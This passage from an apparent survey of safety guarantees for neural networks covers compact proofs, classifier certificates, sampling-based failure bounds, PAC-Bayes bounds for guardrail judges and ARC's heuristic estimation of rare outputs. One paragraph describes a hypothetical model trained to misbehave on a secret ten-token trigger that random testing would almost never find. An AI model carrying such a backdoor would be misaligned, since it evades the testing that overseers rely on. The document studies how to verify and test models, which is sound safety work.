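Andric checked the proof of this theorem in Lean. But the theorem needs an ε_i that holds for every possible input, and his come from ten short prompts with 251 tokens in total. He also assumes, without proof, that the magnification factors for whole blocks hold on all inputs. He states that the result is conditional and gives no guarantee for unseen prompts.

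The factors he could calculate are between 160,000 and 600,000 for the five blocks he lists, which is very pessimistic. In one experiment, he reduced the output of the MLP layer in block 15 to about a third, which changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final vector by up to 42. The six remaining blocks therefore magnified the change about tenfold. If each had a factor of 100,000, the theorem would allow for a magnification of 10³⁰.

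Assuming that blocks don't magnify errors would be too optimistic. The largest error that Andric lists for a block is 0.041, and 22 such errors add up to about 0.9, but the assembled model's internal vectors deviated from the original's by up to 2.13. Either some blocks magnify errors, or the largest errors exceed the ones he lists. The second is plausible, because the errors he lists as worst cases are close to the average errors he reports elsewhere.

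We would still learn little about TinyLlama's behaviour from a tight bound. The replacement blocks have the same architecture as the originals and use copies of their weights, so the errors come only from small numerical differences between two implementations. The theorem would guarantee that the copy behaves like the original, whether the original is right or wrong. The theorem would be more useful if the replacements were simpler than the originals, but then the errors would be larger.

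### Guarantees for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect toxic text. The Llama-based classifier has about eight billion weights, but the certificates cover only its final step, not the layers that turn text into the vector x used in that step. The last layer produces x for one token, and the final step calculates the score z = w·x + b and turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if this number exceeds a threshold.

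The inputs to the proof are therefore regions of vectors. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each model, collected the resulting vectors, and enclosed them in a box rotated to fit the data. Since z is linear, its lowest value in the box can be found by choosing, for each dimension of the box, the end that gives the lower z. This is interval propagation through a single linear layer, so the minimum it finds is exact. If that minimum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box.

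None of the boxes passed. Each had a point below the threshold, for all three classifiers and even when the researchers used several smaller boxes. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they can't turn them back into text, so it is unclear whether any toxic text produces such a vector. The lowest point combines the worst value in every dimension, much like the structureless errors that weaken compact proofs. If the 768 dimensions were equally important and varied independently, this point would lie about 28 times as far from the centre, measured in z, as a typical point.

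The boxes are also a doubtful definition of harm. In a test with 100 toxic and 100 harmless held-out texts, the box for Llama contained only 23 of the toxic ones, so even a successful proof would not have covered the rest. The box for GPT-2 contained 83 of the toxic texts, but also at least 44 of the harmless ones. A point in that box that the classifier doesn't flag may therefore represent a harmless text, correctly classified.

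Kezins and colleagues also tried describing the toxic vectors without a hard boundary. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to the vectors and calculated the probability that a vector drawn from the mixture scores above the threshold. This calculation is exact because a linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian. For example, if z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the classifier flags everything with z above 0, it flags 91% of the distribution.

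At the threshold that best separates toxic from harmless texts, the researchers report 90% coverage for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reaches 100% at a lower threshold, which they set so that the classifier would miss none of the toxic texts in the evaluation. These figures describe vectors drawn from the fitted mixture. They would apply to real toxic texts only if the mixture matched the vectors that such texts produce, which the certificate doesn't establish.

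### Joining local proofs into a global bound

Local proofs combine into a global bound if the input distribution D consists of the regions they cover. Suppose we sample from D by picking one of 10,000 test images at random and changing its colour values in any way within ε. If a verifier has proved local robustness for 66% of the images, the average accuracy under D is at least 66%. Researchers call this figure the certified accuracy.

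Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Here are two of them, for ε = 2/255:

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network seems less robust, but the difference may come from the verifier. If all the images the verifier left unsettled were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

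Verifiers can also prove a bound over all possible inputs when the network has few inputs. One of the competition's problem sets concerns safety certificates for control systems, which must hold in every state the system can be in. The networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Dividing each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier can check one by one. But a network that takes small colour images has 3,072 inputs. A box with ε = 1/255 spans 2/255 of each input's range, so covering all possible images would take at least 127.5³⁰⁷², or about 10⁶⁴⁶⁸, boxes.

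Most of those images are meaningless noise that a proof doesn't need to cover, but excluding them requires a precise definition of the images that matter, which is the same difficulty as defining natural text. Proofs around the test images cover a new photograph only if it falls into one of their boxes.

**Gaussian inputs.** A Gaussian input can take any value, but linear bounds can still cover the distribution if they hold everywhere, because the average of a linear function is its value at the mean. Since ReLU(x) is never below x, its average is at least the average of x. For a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, this gives a lower bound of 2, close to the true average of 2.008. With mean 0, the best linear lower bound gives only 0, while the true average is 0.40. No straight line lies above ReLU everywhere, so an upper bound requires splitting the input range. With one input,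 a single split at zero makes both bounds exact, but splitting each of 36 inputs once gives 69 billion pieces.

*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory, 2026) describes a network with 36 inputs and 18,273 weights that scores how badly a medical risk model fits its data. If the risk model is correct, the network's inputs approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, and the paper's statistical guarantee then requires that each individual score has probability zero. A network with ReLUs could violate this requirement, because its output is constant wherever all the ReLUs in its last layer are inactive.

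Some facts about this network follow exactly from its structure. Far enough from the origin along any ray, the score changes linearly, and one run of the network without its constant terms gives the slope for the rest of that ray. For example, ReLU(2x + 5) eventually rises by 2 for each unit increase in x, just like ReLU(2x). However, Ebrahim and colleagues relied on sampling to check the condition on the whole Gaussian distribution. They drew 200,000 random inputs, found one repeated score, and concluded that any region where the score is constant has a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000.

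## Can statistical bounds give similar assurance at lower cost?

Testing can also produce a guarantee, although a weaker one than a proof. A tester draws inputs at random from the distribution D, runs the network on them and counts the failures. From that count, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate that holds with a stated confidence, usually 95%. The tester doesn't need the weights or any theory of how the network works.

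The calculation is simplest when the test finds no failures. If the network fails on a share p of the distribution and the tester draws n inputs independently, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures.

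If some trials fail, the tester looks for the p at which the chance of seeing so few failures is 5%. For 1,000 trials, the limits are:

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.69% |

The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the network. The computation per run grows only in proportion to the network's size, whereas an exact verifier may need exponentially more time. The statistical bounds are also tight. On the Max-of-K networks for sequences of twenty numbers, the cubic proof certified an accuracy of 88.4%, while the accuracy estimated from a sample was 99.5%. A test of 1,000 sequences with five failures would guarantee an accuracy of at least 98.9% with 95% confidence.

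A proof can take less computation than sampling, though. For sequences of four numbers, the cubic proof certified at least 95.3% accuracy with about as much computation as four runs of the network. A tester would need 63 runs without an error to support the same bound, and then only with 95% confidence. But nobody has found a comparable proof for a language model, while sampling already works on language models.

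### Safety labels and random prompts

A test of a language model needs a precise distribution of prompts and a rule for what counts as a failure. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying both. The user describes the possible prompts as a graph, and the program builds each prompt from a random part of it. In one example, every node is a question that invites a harmful answer, and edges join questions with similar meanings. Each trial is a whole conversation in which the program follows a random path through the graph, asks the model the questions along it, and records a failure if any answer is harmful. Lumos draws the trials independently and calculates limits on the failure rate by the same kind of reasoning as in the table above.

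The limits can also show that a model is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, which takes images and text, on driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, and found that it gives an unsafe response at least 90% of the time. They also found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a language model with four billion weights, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given adversarial prompts.

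In the privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled only the prompts. For each prompt, they used Beaver, a verifier that provides guarantees about all the possible responses. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. A tester who looked at only one response per prompt would rarely see a leak that occurs in one response out of 10,000.

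They argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments, because verifiers that analyse the weights don't scale to language models, lose too much precision, and need access that companies don't give to outsiders. The last reason doesn't apply to the companies themselves. The other two are consistent with the results so far, since verifiers have worked only on small transformers or parts of larger ones.

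Researchers have also looked for a statistical counterpart to local robustness that considers random rewordings instead of the worst small change. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina et al., 2026) derives a limit on how far rewording can shift a logit. In its most general form, the limit is the largest average shift plus √(Vm/φ), where V bounds the variance of the shift, m is the number of prompts covered, and φ is the permitted chance of error. For 100 prompts and 95% confidence, the second term is about 45 standard deviations. The limit is this cautious because it assumes almost nothing about how the shifts are distributed. Testing only how often rewording changes the answer to one prompt is easier. If 200 random rewordings all leave the answer unchanged, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that changes occur less than 1.5% of the time.

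### Bounding the average loss

Log-loss is harder to bound than a failure rate because it has no upper limit. An input that appears once in a million draws could have a loss of a billion, and a sample of a few thousand would probably miss it. Researchers therefore usually bound a smoothed loss, mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, as in the language model Llama-3-8B, and the guess has a weight of one half, every token has a probability of at least 1/256,512. The loss then lies between 1 and 18 bits, where a bit is 0.693 nats. Smoothing adds at most one bit to the loss of any prediction.

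With a range of width Δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

true loss ≤ measured loss + Δ × √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

where N is the number of independent test sequences and δ is the chance of error, here 5%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured a smoothed loss of 5.30 bits for Llama-3-8B on web text. With 5,008 sequences and a range of 17 bits, the margin is 0.29 bits, so the true loss is at most 5.59 bits. A uniform guess would have a loss of 16.97 bits. Halving the margin takes four times as many sequences.

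This result is strong evidence that sampling is enough to bound average loss. The bound covers a whole model with eight billion weights and is within 6% of the measured value. The crosscoder approach to proofs has so far given useful bounds only for single layers of a model with 33 million weights.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal were mainly interested in whether a sparse autoencoder preserves enough of a model's behaviour to support such a bound. They replaced the model's internal vectors at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model as usual. A pool of features, collected from separate text, determined which features the reconstruction could use. They then bounded the loss of the original model by

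loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δ × share of inputs that need features outside the pool

and added a margin for the estimation error in each term. For Llama-3-8B, this bound is 8.24 bits, compared with 5.59 for the direct one. The sampling margins account for about 1.1 bits of the total. The autoencoder's error also enters twice, once because the reconstruction raises the loss by about 0.9 bits and again because the second term adds a similar amount to cover the difference from the original model.

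The layer makes a large difference. The table shows the values that the bounds would approach with unlimited test data:

| Layer | Loss with the reconstruction | Average change in loss | Best possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 26.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.0 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, even the best possible bound is worse than a uniform guess, so more testing could not make it useful. Errors at the early layers start out larger, and the later layers magnify them. The layers differ much less in GPT-2 Small.

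This method and the crosscoder proofs both measure how far a description in terms of features departs from the model. The crosscoder proofs have to assume the worst interactions between errors, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the model and observe the errors' effects. This makes their bounds useful, but it saves no computation, because calculating the change in loss requires running the original model on the same text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter. The indirect bound tests the autoencoder, but fairly leniently, since it only has to beat a uniform guess.

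### Reusing the training data

The limits above hold only if the tester fixes the network before drawing the test sample. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 networks on the same 500 examples and keeps the best. If every network has a true error rate of 10% and they err independently, the best will probably have a test error of around 6% by luck alone. Training also selects from a vast number of possible sets of weights based on their performance on the training examples, so a network's training error can't simply stand in for its true error.

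One can still bound the true error from training data by allowing for the size of the selection. The prover gives each possible network h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. This weighting is called the prior. If the whole calculation may be wrong with probability β, the prover allots β × P(h) of that to network h. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all networks at once,

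R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/β))/(2n)]

where R(h) is the true error rate, R̂(h) is the error rate on the n training examples, and ln(1/P(h)) is the price of having chosen this particular network. With equal weights on 1,000 networks the price is ln(1,000), or 6.9. Since the inequality holds for every network, it doesn't matter how training chose one.

A common prior gives more weight to networks with short descriptions. If a compressed file of b bits describes the network, the prover can set P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ, which makes the penalty term ln(1/P(h)) about 0.693b. To keep the total weight at or below 1, no valid file may be the beginning of another. Recording the file's length ensures this and adds a few bits. Researchers call the result a compression bound.

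PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to a random choice of network. If Q is the probability distribution from which the network comes after training, the price becomes KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. For a single fixed network, it equals ln(1/P(h)). Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, used a sharper inequality that is equivalent to

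kl(R̂‖R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)]/n

Here R̂ and R are the average training and true error rates of networks drawn from Q, and kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the gap between two error rates. To find the bound, one increases R until the two sides are equal. If the tester uses a separate test set instead, the right-hand side shrinks to ln(1/β)/n. With no errors on that set, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − R), and this gives the 3/n rule again.

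These bounds were long useless for large networks because describing such a network takes so many bits. Storing eight billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits, and the simpler formula would then require more than four trillion labelled examples to reduce the margin to ten percentage points. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks with many more weights than training examples. Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024, in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models*. They restricted training to changes describable in few bits and used the smoothed loss to bound the models' errors in predicting the next token. Their later work extended the approach to larger models by treating tokens, instead of whole documents, as data points.

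### Certificates for language model judges

A developer who adapts an existing model can avoid most of the bound's penalty for model complexity. The base model was fixed before the new data arrived, so the prior can include it without adding to the penalty, and only the adaptation needs a description. Lamb and colleagues applied this to judges, language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five guardrail models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights.

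Their smallest adaptation of the eight-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 has one adjustable number for each of the model's 32 layers. Each number is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. Each takes 2 bits and the scale takes 16, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits, apart from a little bookkeeping. For an adaptation of this size, the simpler formula gives a margin of 19 percentage points with 792 examples and one point with 300,567.

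Lamb and colleagues call this method LoRA-GT. It's a compressed form of LoRA, a common way of adapting language models by adding small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. The table gives the range over the five judges on four sets of labelled prompts and responses. An error means the judge's label differs from the dataset's.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
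|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The certificates for ordinary LoRA are all vacuous, because even its shortest description on BeaverTails takes 800,000 bits. The certificates for LoRA-GT are close to the measured error when data is plentiful. Lamb and colleagues also bounded the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label, coded as 0 or 1. Their bounds on BeaverTails range from 0.129 to 0.160, while a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

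On the small datasets, getting a certificate reduces accuracy. On Egida, which consists of attempts to break through a model's safety training, the compressed judges make between 1.3 and 2 times as many errors as the ordinary ones. Setting aside some of the data for testing may be better. If an ordinary judge trained on 90% of Egida made seven errors on the other 79 examples, its true error rate would be at most about 16% with 95% confidence, which is less than half the bound from the PAC-Bayes certificates. When Lamb and colleagues compared the two methods, a separate test set gave the tighter bound once it contained about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets and 1% on Aegis.

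Lamb and colleagues reply that a test-set bound depends only on the measured error and the sample size, so it doesn't explain why a judge works on new data. The guarantee from a compression bound depends on how simple the adaptation is, much as the guarantee from a compact proof depends on the structure found in a network. This is a good reason to study compression bounds, but a developer who only wants to know how often a judge errs doesn't need one.

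Treating the base model as free also assumes that its creators didn't train it on the certification data, which the developer has to check. If they had, the prior would depend on that data and the guarantee would fail. Lamb and colleagues say they aren't aware of any such overlap.

**Stability of training.** Another group of bounds is based on how much the trained network depends on any single training example. If replacing one example hardly changes the loss, the network's training performance can't come from memorising that example. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) combined this idea with interval propagation. They ran the training algorithm with an interval for each weight, wide enough to contain every value that training could have produced if up to k examples had been different. They then used these intervals to calculate how much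 the loss on a new example could change.

A statistical argument then extends the result from the observed training set to others from the same distribution. The calculation discounts changes in loss that need many replacements, takes the largest discounted change, and multiplies it by a correction factor. At the default setting and 95% confidence, this factor is about 3.9, whatever the number of examples. The result bounds the average gap between training loss and true loss over all the training sets one might have drawn, so it doesn't guarantee the loss of the one network a developer has trained. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound for the single network, but it multiplies the possible change in loss by about 246 for 10,000 examples.

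The tests covered small networks and classifiers trained on top of frozen image and language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, but they got looser with depth because the intervals widen from layer to layer. For this reason, the method does not yet work for full language models.

### When a sample isn't enough

Sampling, unlike proof, leaves some chance of error, but that chance falls quickly as trials are added. Reducing it from one in twenty to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many clean trials. At that point, a mistake in the test program is a more likely source of error than an unlucky sample. Proofs are exposed to similar mistakes, as the penalties for wrong answers in the verification competition show.

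Sampling depends much more on the assumption that the inputs are independent. Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts and rewords each in 20 ways. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the 1,000 trials carry only as much information as 50, and a test with no failures gives a limit of 5.8% instead of 0.3%. Developers also invalidate the limit when they fix the failures they find and test again on the same prompts. A proof has neither problem, but it needs a mathematical definition of the input distribution, which nobody has for natural text. A tester can draw prompts at random from a log of real conversations without defining their distribution. The limit then applies to conversations like those in the log, and it may not hold if people start using the model differently.

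**Rare failures** require far more testing than common ones. Testing for a limit of one in a million takes three million conversations. At 1,000 tokens each, with a model of 40 billion weights, they use about 1/1,300 of the computation that trained GPT-3, which a large developer can easily supply. A limit of one in a billion would take about three quarters of GPT-3's training computation. A judge also has to recognise the failures. If the judge detects only half of them, the tester needs twice as many conversations. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, three million conversations produce about 3,000 false alarms, which people would have to check. The lowest certified error rate that Lamb and colleagues obtained for their five judges is 16.9%, so the judges' labels alone couldn't establish a limit anywhere near one in a million.

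It is therefore plausible, as Filan suggests, that proofs matter when bad behaviour occurs only on inputs that are hard to find. But a proof has this advantage only if it rules out nearly all failures. The 95.3% bound for Max-of-K allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, far more than a test of 1,000 sequences with no failures would allow. Some proofs for permutation networks do certify almost 100%, and a local robustness proof rules out every failure within its small region.

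Deliberately hidden failures are harder still. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret ten-token trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of that length, so random testing will practically never hit the right one. A bound on average loss would be of little help even if it were proved, because the trigger is so improbable that it hardly affects the average. The theorem would have to cover every prompt or use a distribution in which the trigger is common, and the prover would have to choose that distribution without knowing the trigger. For rare failures that are not hidden in this way, researchers have also tried to estimate the failure rate from the weights, but these estimates have no guarantee.

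## Could estimates that are not proofs work better?

ARC believes they could, at least for large networks, where it considers provable guarantees unworkable. It would assume by default, rather than prove, that no hidden pattern makes a network's small errors add up. It would then calculate a best guess from the weights and revise it whenever someone points out structure the guess left out. ARC calls this a heuristic explanation and the resulting number a heuristic estimate.

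Heuristic estimates and proofs differ most when there are many small errors. For the 10,000 errors of 0.01 considered earlier, a heuristic estimate of the total is zero, give or take about 1, while a proof must allow for 100. But no argument Q proves that the estimate is a valid bound.

### The presumption of independence

The basic rule comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

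E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

If one alarm goes off on 10% of days and another on 20%, we would guess that both go off on 2% of days. If we then learn that both respond to smoke, we should raise the estimate. Christiano and colleagues note that people reason like this all the time, often successfully, but without formal rules. They propose the heuristic estimator, an algorithm that would make such estimates systematically, as a possible way to formalize this reasoning.

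The estimator passes means and variances through a network's layers, instead of the worst cases a verifier would pass. The earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), equals the absolute value of x. If a second layer subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, interval propagation gives no upper limit on the average output, because a Gaussian input can be arbitrarily large.

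The output of each of the first two ReLUs has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The means add up to 0.80, and if we presume independence, the variances add up to 0.68. Subtracting 1 gives a mean of −0.20. If we treat this sum as Gaussian too, the last ReLU has an average output of 0.24.

Now suppose someone points out that the first two ReLUs are never active together. Their product is then always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.40², or −0.16. The variance of the sum falls to 0.68 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36, and the estimate changes:

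| | Variance of the sum | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, presuming independence | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Estimate, with the covariance included | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| True value | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The revised estimate is much better, but it is still inaccurate because the absolute value of x isn't Gaussian. The first estimate was too high and the revised one is too low, so neither is a bound.

### An estimate for the Max-of-K network

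*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to the transformer that finds the largest of a few integers. Wu's explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are. The cubic proof's average bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy.

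The two methods measure slightly different things. Wu estimates the soft accuracy, which is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, and he counts only sequences without repeated numbers, which make up 91% of all sequences of four. The comparison is also an easy test for an estimate, because the network is almost always right and guessing 100% would be off by only 0.08 points. A harder test would use networks whose accuracy varies widely and check whether the estimates vary with it.

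### Surprise accounting

Closeness to the truth can't be the only measure of an explanation, since an estimate may be right by luck. ARC's second measure is surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The measure has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

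The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. It corresponds to proof length, and the second part corresponds to tightness, but both are measured in bits, so one can add them.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed both halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

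With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits. A brute-force proof would likewise check 256 cases.

The next explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The total falls to about 107 bits.

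The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each position where an input enters the circuit, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At each position further in, either both halves have one or neither does. Corresponding signals in the two halves therefore tend to be opposites. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation between these signals would start at −1 and halve at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. That raises the chance of a TRUE output from 75% to 78.1%. But checking 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits, so the total barely changes.

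Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Describing this takes 7 more bits for the seven pairs of gates and completes the explanation. Because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
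| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Pattern of NOT gates added | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates added | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Only the last of the three explanations is a proof. ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to be a proof in general. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect to do no better than treating the output as random.

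Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for structure. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and then fixed 23 yes-or-no features of the rest to make the output TRUE, which amounts to 23 bits of optimisation. The best explanation found also has a total surprise of 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, nobody knows how many bits of optimisation went into the weights, and the size of the weight file gives only an upper limit.

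### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Estimates from the weights or activations would be most useful for outputs too rare for sampling to find. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They estimated how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish tokens.

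The researchers first ran each model 4.3 billion times on each of eight input distributions to estimate the true probability of each output token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about 65,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would usually not produce such a token in so few runs.

One group of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, each sample of it counts for 1/1,000. This works only if the method finds inputs that produce the output.

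The other group, activation extrapolation, doesn't have to find any inputs that produce the target token. Its main method records the model's final internal vector on each of the 65,536 runs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token.

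Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with a loss of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
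| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen independently | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and recombining activations lost much of its advantage over a constant guess as the models got deeper. Even the best result for four layers, a loss of 1.48, is far from precise. Overestimating every probability about elevenfold would give the same loss. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Such probabilities would not be available for a failure too rare to observe.

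When they gave the recombination method many more samples, it improved but levelled off below the importance-sampling methods. They concluded that the presumption of independence was the cause. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the method guarantees only that the two parts are uncorrelated, and that activations in language models have extreme outliers that can make uncorrelated parts depend on each other.

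Suppose each part is usually 0 but jumps to +10 or −10 in one run out of 100, with either sign equally likely. The recombination method estimates that both parts are +10 in one run out of 40,000. The true figure is one in 400 if the jumps always happen in the same runs, with unrelated signs, and zero if they never happen in the same run. The parts are uncorrelated in both cases. In the 2026 tests, the resulting errors were mainly overestimates.

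The same paper notes that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate drops to zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given output is hopeless, but treating the output as random gives its probability. They remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though it did worse than importance sampling, because it could lead to new ways of making rare outputs rarer. By contrast, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, an established method in which developers search for inputs that cause the unwanted output and train the model on them.

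### Can calculation from the weights beat sampling?

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made sampling the benchmark for all its estimates. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets an estimator match or beat random sampling. An estimator given as much computation as N runs of the network should have an average squared error no larger than that of N random runs.

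The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use the known outputs for those 100 inputs but keep its estimate of 0 for all others until it was given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

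Using structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. ARC's explanations could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them.

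Sampling is hard to beat. Testing four random sequences takes about as much computation as the cubic Max-of-K proof and would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, while the proof's bound is 4.6 points from the truth.

**Random networks.** ARC's clearest success is with untrained MLPs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a particular network with random weights when its inputs are Gaussian. The method, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation above. A distribution's first two orders of cumulants are its means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far it departs from a Gaussian. The method estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, without running the network.

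For networks of a fixed depth, they prove that the method reaches a given error with less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small error target. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using 17 billion random runs to establish the true averages:

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for the same computation |
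|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger, once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage is even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

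A presumption of independence also works best in networks with random weights. The covariance between two neurons shrinks as the layer gets wider, typically in proportion to 1/√n for n neurons, so ignoring complicated interactions causes little error. Training can make particular higher-order interactions important, and ARC says its algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track.

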